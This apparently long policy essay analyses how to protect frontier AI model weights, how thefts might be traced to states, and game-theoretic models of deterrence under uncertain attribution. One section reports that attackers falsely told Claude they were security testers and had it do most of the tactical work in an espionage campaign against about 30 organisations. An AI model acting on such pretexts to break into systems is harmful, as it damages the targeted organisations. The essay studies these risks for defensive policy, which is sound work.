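One method in the review is particularly well suited to protecting weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that the group can answer users' questions but cannot be used in a larger training run. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could confirm it without seeing any code. The same limit would slow a thief. If the chips hold a two-terabyte model and can send out only one megabyte a second,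 copying the model would take about 23 days. A megabyte holds well over 100,000 words of text, so the chips could still serve many users.

However, the limit would have to apply to the whole building, because a thief who controlled a hundred such groups and took a different part of the model from each would need less than six hours.

Outsiders cannot see many weaknesses, such as careless staff and flaws in the software that guards the weights. An auditor whom both governments trust could examine these and tell the other government only whether the developer met the agreed level. The auditor would need access to the developer's internal systems. Anthropic, for example, complained that RAND had assessed it without such access. But the auditor's files would then describe the defences of several frontier laboratories, and foreign intelligence services would try to steal those files.

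Alternatively, the two governments could hire a neutral team to try to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights, and share only the result. A failed attempt would be reassuring evidence that the weights are safe from criminals. It would be weaker evidence that they are safe from a leading state, which would be very unlikely to give the testers its best methods.

Hardware might eventually reduce the need for trust. Some AI chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. Such a chip might prove to a foreign government that a developer is running the agreed security software without exposing the weights. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state, the kind of attacker at issue here. They were more hopeful about a secure processor in a tamper-detecting case.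 In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

Employees can also reveal what technical checks miss. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and can cover a wide range of claims. An engineer, for example, knows whether colleagues follow the rule that two people must approve access to the weights. California's law already provides for reports from employees, but inspectors would learn little from interviews in a country where employees cannot safely contradict the government.

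On present evidence, states could begin with inspections and trusted auditors, but not with remote technical proof. Any of these checks would cover only the sites a government declared. If it kept a second copy of the weights at a secret, less secure site, inspectors could approve the declared site and miss the secret one.

States have another reason to accept such checks. Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights among the work that must start early, because some other agreements on AI would depend on it. For example, governments that agreed to monitor how a dangerous model is used could watch the data centre that runs it, but this would achieve little if someone had already taken a copy elsewhere.

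### The complaint that these duties leave the thief free

Under these duties, a victim has to pay for better security, let inspectors in and admit its failures, while the state that stole from it has made no promise not to steal. The burden would also fall most heavily on the United States, which is home to most of the leading developers and would have the most to secure and the most thefts to report. American officials could reasonably ask why they should accept foreign inspectors when they could order their own companies to improve security. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that international cooperation may be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if strong security and chip export controls preserve the American lead.

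Supporters can reply that the state that stole the model also belongs to the system. Once it receives a notice about the stolen model, it has to remove its copy, refuse to answer, or deny in writing that it has one. It also exposes itself or someone else to a complaint if it openly passes the model to its companies or rents foreign computers to run it. These limits matter because many uses of a model need more computing power than an intelligence service has of its own.

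The reply is convincing about criminals, middlemen and governments that might buy a stolen copy, but much weaker about a capable state that steals a model and runs it only in its secret data centres. That state could answer every notice with a denial that its rivals could not disprove. Only the duty to secure the weights offers much protection against such a state.

Protective duties could also shift blame from the thief to the victim. If states agreed on how well a victim should guard its weights but said nothing about stealing them, a thief could blame the theft on the victim's poor security. A sentence condemning such theft would prevent this, even if nobody could enforce it. Governments that want to keep stealing weights would probably be the least willing to add it.

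## How hard it is to trace a theft of weights to a state

The four views differ first on how often anyone could trace a theft of weights to a government. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state stole frontier weights, so there is no success rate for tracing such thefts. The available evidence comes from how attribution works for other targets and from a few related AI cases.

Rid and Buchanan (2015), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty, rather than a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or don't. Investigators ask how the intruders got in (the tactical level), what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker would run it (the operational level), and who was responsible and why (the strategic level). Rid and Buchanan write that "attribution is what states make of it", meaning that the result depends heavily on how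 much skill, time and political attention a government gives to the case.

Other scholars worry that only the accusing government will believe the result. Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, start from the 2015 theft of US personnel records, after which China called the American suspicions neither "responsible nor scientific". They ask what a responsible and scientific accusation would look like, and whether the American process achieves its aims. This is a fair challenge to Rid and Buchanan, who mostly explain how a government can convince itself, because enforcing a norm also requires convincing others.

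### Noticing the theft

If someone copies a developer's weights, the developer has no reason to investigate unless it notices the copying or somebody tips it off. When hackers black out a city, by contrast, the grid's operators know within seconds that something is wrong. They may first suspect a storm or a failed part, but they will keep looking for the cause.

The size of the weight files gives the developer some chance of spotting a theft. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, pasted internal documents into a notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, copied over roughly a year. As plain text, those pages would take up perhaps 50 megabytes. A two-terabyte model is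 some 40,000 times larger, so nobody could steal it this way. But developers also move weights between data centres for ordinary reasons, and a thief could try to disguise the copying as one of those transfers.

Late discovery also makes the later steps harder. A hosting company may have deleted its records by the time anyone asks for them, and the intruders may have abandoned the servers they used.

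### Technical evidence and intelligence

An attack on a power grid tends to leave a lot of evidence. The attackers have to learn how particular equipment works and send it harmful commands, often with software written for that purpose, which investigators can compare with code from earlier attacks. But someone copying weights may need only a stolen password and the developer's own file-transfer tools, which reveal little about who used them.

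The route the data took is also becoming less useful for identifying the thief. Lawfare reported that in April 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from several other countries warned of a "major shift" by Chinese hackers towards networks of hijacked smart devices. An investigator may therefore trace stolen data only as far as a hijacked home router. Lawfare notes that governments can also disrupt these networks, and a government that takes one over may learn who was using it.

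Intelligence agencies can look for evidence on the attackers' side by intercepting messages, recruiting informants or breaking into the attackers' computers. They might find orders to attack a power grid this way, or a foreign engineer's complaint about how hard a stolen model is to run. For weights, this is probably the most promising method, since an agency that finds the copy has evidence of the theft even if the developer never noticed it. Finding the copy would not necessarily show who stole the weights, because the holder could have bought them.

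Political context is less help in identifying who stole model weights than who caused a blackout. An attack on a power grid often comes during a war or crisis, which points to a suspect. A frontier model is worth stealing whether or not there is a war or crisis, and several states and many criminals would like one.

### A worked example

Analysts can still shorten the list of suspects before they look at the evidence. *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes first identifying the states that have both the capacity and the incentive to use non-state hackers, to reduce false accusations. Strong security also helps, because if a developer's defences would stop criminals, a successful theft is itself a reason to suspect a leading state.

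Suppose a developer finds its weights copied, and analysts think one of three hacking groups must be responsible. From the groups' past targets and abilities, the analysts assign them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They then find that the intruders used an unusual arrangement of relay servers, and judge that the first group would leave such a trace with probability 0.6, the second with 0.2 and the third with 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each group's prior probability by the matching likelihood and divides by the sum of the three products.

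| Suspect | Prior | Likelihood of the evidence | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Second group | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Third group | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The analysts are now fairly confident that the first group stole the weights. But if there is only an even chance that the group's government directed it to do so, even assuming the group is guilty, the probability that the government directed the theft is 0.79 × 0.5, or about 0.39 (assuming it doesn't also direct the other groups). So the government probably did not direct the theft, even though investigators have probably found the thieves.

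More technical evidence would not help much. Even if the analysts became certain about the group, the probability of state direction would rise only to 0.5. If their confidence about the group stayed at 0.79 but they learned enough to raise the chance that a state directed that group from 0.5 to 0.9, the overall probability would reach 0.71. Evidence of direction, such as an intercepted order, would therefore help more at this point than another month of studying servers.

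The result also depends on which suspects the analysts consider. Suppose they should have allowed a 20% chance that the thief was a group they had never heard of, and that such a group would leave this trace with probability 0.3. The probability that the first group did it then falls to about 0.66, and the probability that a state directed the theft falls to 0.33. Analysts can also count the same suspicion twice. If they gave a group high initial odds because its government wants frontier AI, they cannot then treat the fact that the target was an AI laboratory as new evidence against it.

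### When a group's act counts as a state's

In its 2001 articles on state responsibility, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual test for whether a state is responsible for an act. A state is responsible for what its own organs do, including its army and intelligence services, even when officers exceed their orders. It is also responsible for a private group's act if the group carried it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. International law does not express this responsibility as a probability.

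The International Court of Justice has interpreted "control" strictly. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels and helped select their targets. It still did not attribute the rebels' violations of the laws of war to the United States, because the United States had not been shown to have "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, "overall control", to organised armed groups. The International Court kept its own test in 2007.

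A theft by a hacking contractor can easily fail to meet that standard. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a group that the FBI calls QTFY, which worked for a company in Nanjing from 2018 until June 2026. The company's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army, and US officials say the group's targets included NASA and the Senate. Those contracts are strong evidence of a relationship with the state, but attributing a particular break-in to China under the strict test would require evidence that a state client ordered or controlled it. If the contractor stole a model on its own initiative and sold it to the ministry afterwards, the theft would probably remain a private act. A state can also become responsible for a private act by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own, but a ministry that ran a stolen model in secret would not be acknowledging the theft.

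*The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* discusses technical and legal obstacles to attributing cyberattacks and proposes a model of attribution better suited to computer networks. The proposal covers attacks grave enough to justify self-defence, so it would not apply to secretly copying weights.

A voluntary norm can cover looser ties between a state and a group than the law does. Norm 13(f) covers a state that "knowingly" supports an operation, which would include a state that paid and equipped a group without choosing its targets, if it knew what the group was doing. A norm on weights with the same wording would require less proof about the chain of command, but a victim would still have to show what officials knew.

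### Deciding to make an accusation

A government has to say something after a blackout because the public demands an explanation, but it can keep quiet about a theft of weights. So can the developer, which may fear for its reputation. The best evidence may also be the hardest to publish, because an intelligence agency that found the copy in a foreign data centre will not want to reveal how it got inside.

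In their 2021 report, the UN experts urged caution in accusing states. They wrote that accusations "should be substantiated", encouraged the authorities of the victim and of the suspected state to consult each other, and warned that invoking a state's responsibility involves "complex technical, legal and political considerations". They set no standard of proof and did not ask accusers to publish their evidence, so a government can follow this guidance by consulting privately and substantiating its case to allies. The accused state may well be telling the truth if it replies that it has seen no evidence.

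### What model fingerprinting could show

Tracing a theft is easier if the thief offers the stolen model to the public, because the developer can then test it. One method, model fingerprinting, checks for behaviour that an independent model would be very unlikely to share. For example, the developer might train its model to answer each of three nonsense phrases with a particular word, drawn at random from a list of a thousand. An unrelated model that picked words at random from the same list would give all three answers about once in a billion attempts (1/1,000³).

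Such phrases could also help distinguish theft from distillation. A company that distils a model learns from the model's answers to its questions, and it is unlikely to ask about a secret nonsense phrase. Ordinary quirks are weaker evidence of theft because they can spread through distillation. For instance, a model that introduces itself by a rival's name may have picked up the name from the rival's outputs or from web pages that quote them.

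If the suspect publishes its model's weights, or investigators seize them, analysts can compare them directly with the original's. Developers start training from random values, so two models trained separately will not match number for number, even if they share a design. A stolen copy usually stays close to the original even after the thief trains it a little further.

Each method has weaknesses. Further training may erase the secret phrases, and a thief can filter what users ask. The developer must also prove that it chose the phrases in advance, perhaps by leaving a sealed copy with a third party. Otherwise, a dishonest company could search a competitor's model for odd behaviour and call it a fingerprint.

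Even a perfect match would show only where the model came from. The company serving it might have bought the weights from a criminal or received them from an intelligence service. Still, investigators would have a company to question, which they would not have if they had traced the theft only to a network of hijacked routers. A developer could learn a little more by giving each stored copy of the weights values that differ too little to affect the model's answers. A recovered file would then show which copy the thief took, and investigators could concentrate on the people and systems with access to that copy.

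Fingerprinting does not work on a model that stays inside a government data centre, because outsiders cannot send it questions or inspect its files. The government could also use the stolen model to train a new one and release only the new one. Its weights would not match the developer's, the secret phrases would probably be absent, and the developer's service would have no record of the outputs used for training. Fingerprinting is more useful against companies and careless thieves than against an intelligence service that keeps the model to itself.

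### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling AI models in early 2026, and the White House did the same in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The most detailed public accusation came on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, across millions of exchanges.

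Distillation is easier to trace than a theft of weights, because the developers can examine the questions they received and the models that the accused companies built from the answers. The companies tried to hide by buying access through resellers that disguised the user's details and through a grey market of relays known as "transfer stations". The agencies still listed which American models each company had copied from and, in many cases, which skills it wanted to copy.

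The agencies were much less definite about the Chinese government. They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but gave no evidence for this judgement. Awareness is weaker than direction or support. At most, it amounts to knowing tolerance, and the agencies called even awareness only likely. They may have classified evidence for a stronger claim, but other governments can't assess evidence they haven't seen.

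The dates also need explaining. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek drew on twelve American models to train its R1 and V3 models. The twelve include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, yet the agencies date R1 to early 2025. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 after their first release, which may explain some of the mismatch. An error in the dates would not disprove the campaign, but it would make the accusation easier to dismiss as unsubstantiated.

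China's response mostly concerned whether distillation is wrong. In China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026), Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry said the accusations had no legal basis and called distillation a common and neutral technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also said American companies had distilled Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

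In its full statement, in CCTV News' *商务部回应美方所谓AI蒸馏指控* (2026), the ministry also attacks the American companies' terms of use, which exclude whole regions, and objects to security agencies intervening in a commercial matter. It does not respond to the claim that the Chinese government knew about the alleged distillation. A government accused of stealing weights could hardly defend the theft as normal industry practice, so it would be more likely to deny the facts.

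### Anthropic's report on a state-sponsored campaign

A company can also accuse a state before any government does. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed someone using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation while it banned accounts and notified victims. It published its findings in November.

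According to the report, the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the attack, and humans approved important steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it.

There is far less information about who the operators were. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article carried by The Star, reports that Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its attribution but did not disclose how it had identified the hackers. Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, had not read Anthropic's report but complained of "accusations made without evidence".

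The details Anthropic published about the operation do not establish a link to a state, though it may have had good evidence, such as payment records or account details, and good reasons to withhold it. Anthropic described the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, but also reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools and warned that less experienced attackers might now be able to carry out similar attacks. If that is right, sophistication is weaker evidence of state involvement than it used to be. The term "state-sponsored" also leaves unclear whether the Chinese government ordered the operation, paid for it or merely protected the people involved.

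### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

In the Ding case, investigators knew the thief's name, had the files and could present evidence to a jury. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes their evidence of his links to China. While at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. In late 2023 he applied for a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help China have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". Prosecutors also presented evidence that he planned to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

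The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria later threw out the espionage convictions, partly because of timing. Ding had finished uploading the files by April 2023, but the evidence that he planned to work with Chinese government entities came from September and October. Chhabria said at a June hearing that it was "very hard" to infer Ding's earlier intent from what he did later. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, after making those plans, but the judge doubted that they had presented the download to the jury as a theft.

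Even the espionage convictions would have proved little about China's role, because prosecutors did not have to show that anyone in Beijing ordered the theft. They had to prove only that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or an entity it controlled. Ding had argued earlier that he could not be guilty because no government had sponsored the theft, but Chhabria rejected the argument because the law does not require state sponsorship, Courthouse News reported.

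The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that prosecutors usually prove intent to benefit a foreign government through communications, payments or a documented relationship. An intelligence service that recruited an engineer to steal weights would try to leave no such evidence. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which gives little reason to think professionals directed it. There may have been no state operation to find, so Ding's case may understate how much evidence a real one would produce.

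Governments can act without waiting for a court. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network while he was appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Criminal cases can take too long to be useful. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned steelmaker. According to *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, a note by the law firm Sidley, a criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result.

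### Whether AI agents make attribution harder

AI agents have helped investigators in some ways. GTG-1002 used Claude, which ran on Anthropic's computers, so the company could see the operators' requests, which peaked at several per second. Claude also kept orderly notes of what it had broken into and taken. Investigators who seized such notes from an attacker's server would have a better record than most human hackers leave. Anthropic's investigators also used Claude to analyse the data.

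A state that wanted frontier weights would be foolish to plan the theft on an American company's service, because the company could see its instructions. It could instead run a freely available model on its own machines. Lee describes an operation in July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking Taiwanese government systems. They compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli security company that investigated, could not determine which model the attackers had used.

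Agents also weaken some of the clues that investigators use to tell groups apart. Common tools replace custom software that might resemble a group's earlier work. AI has also removed the skill advantage that once separated state hackers from lone criminals, according to CyberScoop's (2026) summary of Anthropic's September threat report. An agent can work through the night, so the hours of activity reveal less about the attacker's time zone, although human approvals may still follow office hours.

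In the worked example, if AI tools make the three groups harder to distinguish, the likelihoods might become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 instead of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability for the first group would then drop from 0.79 to 0.57, and the probability of state direction from 0.39 to 0.29.

Agents probably make a careful state harder to identify and a careless one easier to identify. They have much less effect on how hard it is to link the hackers to their government, because people still have to choose the target, approve the budget and receive the model. Any of those people could leave behind a message or talk to an informant.

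### What would settle the question

Counting published attributions would be a poor way to measure how hard tracing is, because the count leaves out thefts that nobody noticed or that victims kept quiet about. Developers could get better evidence from blind trials. Several outside teams would try to copy a dummy file the size of a real model, with some teams imitating others' methods. Investigators who didn't know which teams had taken part would then try to detect the copying and identify who did it. After enough trials, the developer would know how often it missed a theft and how often its investigators blamed the wrong team. It would learn little about how hard it is to show that a state directed a theft, since no real government would be hiding its orders.

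Intelligence agencies could estimate how often developers miss thefts. If agencies found ten stolen models by watching the thieves, and the developers had already noticed two of those thefts, the developers' detection rate would be about 20%. The estimate would be reliable only if the agencies found thefts independently of the developers. If they looked only where a developer had already reported a suspected theft, the detection rate would appear far higher than it is.

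To find out how often attributions to governments are correct, somebody would have to compare old accusations with what later emerged from defectors, court files or leaked contracts. This could be slow, judging by QTFY, which had operated for about eight years when the United States seized its platforms. A regulator could make this comparison possible by keeping a confidential file on every reported theft, recording how confident investigators were at the time, and reopening it years later. If a decade of such files showed that investigators had linked most detected thefts to the right government, the case for bans and retaliation would be much stronger.

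## Whether a norm can deter when the culprit is uncertain

A secret theft takes a heavier penalty to deter than an open attack does, because the thief discounts the penalty by the chance of escaping it. For a government that weighs an operation purely by what it expects to gain and lose, a penalty is a deterrent if:

chance of detection × chance of attribution × penalty > chance of success × gain

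The chance of attribution means the chance that a victim who has noticed the operation blames the right state. Gain and penalty are in the same arbitrary units, and the numbers in the table are illustrations rather than estimates.

| Operation | Detection | Attribution | Success | Gain | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a power grid | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 10 | Above 12.5 |
| Theft of weights | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 10 | Above 50 |
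| Theft of weights from a better-protected developer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 10 | Above 15 |

On these numbers, the victim of a weight theft has to threaten a punishment four times as large as the victim of a grid attack does. Better security removes most of that difference, even if tracing doesn't improve. Better tracing alone would have the same effect only if victims punished the right state after two in three thefts, up from one in five.

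The calculation assumes that a victim always punishes a state it has identified and never punishes anyone over a false alarm. If a state had a 5% chance of being penalised even when nobody had stolen anything, stealing would add only 15 percentage points to its risk, and the penalty would have to exceed 67. The probabilities are also the thief's own estimates. Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, points out that an attacking government knows what it did but can't be sure how good the victim's forensics and intelligence are. An agency that estimated its overall risk of punishment at 10% instead of 20% would not be deterred by any penalty below 100.

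Nye also describes entanglement, which the sum does not include. When an attacker's economy depends on the victim's, an attack harms both. For example, a Chinese attack that shut down the American power grid would damage China too. Copying weights leaves the victim's economy running, so entanglement does little to discourage the theft.

### How one aggressive state shelters the others

The sum also leaves out other suspects. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that faces several potential attackers. At most one of them, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then decides whether to retaliate against anyone, based on evidence that may be missing or misleading.

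Each attacker privately knows how much it would gain from attacking, on a scale where suffering retaliation is a loss of 1. The defender gains y, between 0 and 1, from retaliating against the guilty state, but loses 1 − y if it retaliates against an innocent one. It therefore retaliates only when the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. If y is 0.25, it has to be more than 75% sure.

A state attacks if its gain exceeds the extra risk of retaliation that attacking brings:

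extra risk = sum over all possible evidence s of [a(s) − b(s)] × r(s)

Here a(s) is the probability of evidence s if the state attacks, b(s) is the probability of the same evidence if nobody attacks, and r(s) is the chance that the defender then retaliates against that state. The defender can miss an attack, see one that never happened, or blame the wrong party. In 1998, for example, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into US military networks. The United States blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate.

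The main result is that when one state becomes more aggressive, the others are less likely to face retaliation. Suppose the evidence after a theft is three times as likely if State B did it as if State A did. If both steal equally often, the probability that B is guilty is 75%, and a victim that requires 70% certainty will retaliate. If A starts stealing twice as often, the same evidence gives only a 60% probability that B is guilty. The victim then does nothing, so B can steal more freely.

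This does not spiral without limit, because suspicion depends on how often each state attacks relative to the others. If all of them attacked twice as often, none would become less suspect. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has a single equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own.

The result is a reason not to watch only the most likely thief of model weights. If the United States concentrated on China and ignored everyone else, other states would steal more, and their thefts would give China more cover. States may also imitate each other deliberately. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, an impostor prefers to imitate a state that is already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify.

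### When better evidence weakens deterrence

In this model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Detecting more attacks also strengthens it if the defender can attribute the additional attacks as reliably as the ones it already detected, but can weaken it if the additional attacks are hard to attribute.

Baliga and colleagues give an example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. Iran retaliates when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks. Every Israeli attack it detects leaves type X evidence, while the Saudi attacks it detects leave type X or type Y equally often. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. After seeing X, Iran is 76% sure that Israel attacked, and after seeing Y it is certain that Saudi Arabia did, so it retaliates in both cases.

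Iran then becomes able to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, which leave evidence Y. Since Y could now come from an attack by either country, Iran stops retaliating after it, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. This makes Saudi Arabia a more likely source of X, so Iran's confidence in Israel's guilt after X falls below 75%, and it stops retaliating altogether. Israel and Saudi Arabia then both attack whenever they can.

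A developer could have the same problem if a new alarm mostly detected thieves who were hard to tell apart because they used stolen passwords and ordinary tools. The alarm might still be worth installing because it could help the developer stop a transfer in progress, a benefit the model leaves out.

Looking for conclusive proof can also weaken deterrence. In another example, the United States retaliates two times in three when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, and North Korea attacks at 25% of its opportunities. American investigators then discover code that only North Korea uses and that they can find in a quarter of its attacks. When they don't find it, they suspect a false alarm, and the United States retaliates only one time in three. North Korea's attacks rise to 33% of its opportunities. If developers hid a mark in each copy of their weights, investigators could similarly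 dismiss a real theft because the mark was missing.

If a defender can commit in advance to a policy on retaliation, it does better and every attacker attacks less often. Under the best policy, the defender retaliates more after strong evidence but may retaliate less after weak evidence, because once the policy deters most attacks, a larger share of weak signals are false alarms. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), Baliga and colleagues recommend retaliating aggressively when an attack's origin is clear and holding back when it isn't.

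These results depend on attackers having at least a rough idea of how good the defender's evidence is. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024) reviewed 80 technical papers and found that game theory largely leaves out the kinds of uncertainty that matter in practice. Baliga and colleagues do include uncertainty about the culprit, but nobody has the data to estimate their probabilities for weight theft, so the examples show possible outcomes without establishing how likely they are.

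### When a victim does better to keep quiet

Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender would always want to retaliate if it knew who was guilty. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) drop that assumption in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*. In their "blame game", an attacker decides whether to strike, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker.

The attacker is "vulnerable" if blame would hurt it, for instance through a counterattack or a loss of standing. The victim is "knowledgeable" if it can attribute the attack convincingly and knows whether blame would hurt the attacker. The attacker gains G by attacking. If the victim blames a vulnerable attacker, the attacker loses l and the victim gains g. If the attacker is not vulnerable, the accusation is empty, and the victim loses c if it is knowledgeable and C, which is at least as large, if it isn't.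 A knowledgeable victim that stays silent loses N, because the public asks why it has done nothing. Any other victim that stays silent loses n, which is no larger than N.

A victim that is not knowledgeable has to rely on v, its estimate of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. Blame is worth vg − (1 − v)C on average and silence is worth −n, so the victim should blame the attacker if:

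v > (C − n) / (g + C)

As an illustration, let C be 6 and g be 4. After a blackout, the victim might lose 4 by staying silent because of public anger, so it should accuse if it sees more than a 20% chance that blame will hurt the accused state. After a theft of weights that the public has not heard about, it might lose nothing by staying silent, and the threshold rises to 60%.

Edwards and colleagues call a victim "confident" if its estimate is above the threshold. The outcomes are as follows.

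| Attacker | Victim | Does the attacker strike? | Does the victim blame it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Knowledgeable or confident | Only if G > l | Yes |
| Vulnerable | Neither | Yes, unless it thinks the probability of a knowledgeable victim is above G/l | No |
| Not vulnerable | Knowledgeable | Yes | Only if N > c |
| Not vulnerable | Confident but not knowledgeable | Yes | Yes, at a cost to itself |
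| Not vulnerable | Neither | Yes | No |

If blame can't hurt an attacker, it will always attack, however well the victim can trace the attack. For example, when Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not at first acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. Syria had no good response, and accusing Israel without one would have made Syria look weak. Blame would similarly do little to hurt a state that runs a stolen model in secret and has little to lose from sanctions.

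Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its attribution, and should instead reduce the attacker's gain or make blame more damaging. This seems too strong, because in their results a vulnerable attacker may strike when it expects the victim to be ignorant. Better attribution would deter that attacker if its loss from being blamed (l) is larger than its gain from attacking (G).

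The blame game starts after the victim notices the attack, so it leaves out undetected thefts. It also barely covers blaming the wrong party, which is a real risk. Edwards and colleagues list a data theft from the bank JPMorgan Chase as Russian, but Nye notes that by 2015 the US Justice Department had attributed it to a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

### What a norm could change

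Neither model includes norms, but both suggest how a norm might help. Most directly, it could raise the penalty by bringing in more states. If the victim can impose a penalty of 20 and its partners another 40, the total of 60 exceeds the threshold of 50 for a theft of weights. In the blame game, the partners' support could also make an attacker vulnerable when the victim alone could not hurt it.

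But partners may want more proof than the victim does. If the evidence convinces them in only half the cases and the victim acts alone in the rest, the average penalty is 40 and the thief's expected loss is 8 (0.2 × 40), below its gain of 10. Many states may not join in at all. A study of how governments understand responsible behaviour in cyberspace, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), reports that most of them avoid publicly naming culprits. The Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that deterrence in cyberspace depends mainly on political resolve, and a voluntary norm cannot guarantee that.

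A norm could reduce the penalty for theft if it made it easy for states to condemn a theft instead of imposing sanctions. Baliga and colleagues find that, in their model, gaining a more destructive way to retaliate always improves deterrence, while gaining a milder one can weaken it, because a defender that is unsure of the culprit is tempted to choose the milder one.

A norm could lower or raise the amount of proof that states demand before they retaliate. If allies' support for the victim raised the benefit of punishing the right state from 0.25 to 0.4, a defender in the model would retaliate when 60% sure instead of 75%. All potential thieves would then steal less often. The UN experts' advice that accusations "should be substantiated" could have the opposite effect if governments took it to require near certainty. The policy that works best in the model is closer to an agreed standard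 of proof and a commitment to act whenever a case meets it.

Governments could also need less proof if they held a state responsible for groups under its control. In 2008 Israel warned Hamas, which governed Gaza, that it would hold Hamas accountable for any rocket attack from Gaza, even by another group. Edwards and colleagues say that Hamas then usually restrained those groups. The warning worked because Hamas was able to restrain them. Baliga and colleagues warn against going further and blaming a government for every cyberattack that comes from its territory.

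A norm might help even if only some states followed it. If several potential thieves stopped stealing weights, victims would suspect each remaining one more after a theft, so each would have more to fear. But victims would have to know who had really stopped. A state that promised to stop and was believed, but kept stealing, would draw less suspicion than before.

### Restraint without punishment

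A norm can also deter through reputation. Nye argues that breaking a norm can damage a state's standing by more than the attack is worth, even if nobody retaliates. Nye says in one passage that attribution is not a large factor for such taboos, but in another that norms need "some degree of attribution" to work. The second statement is more plausible for reputation, since other governments cannot think less of a state for a theft they never suspected it of. However, a state's own officials can refuse to break a norm they accept, even when nobody would find out.

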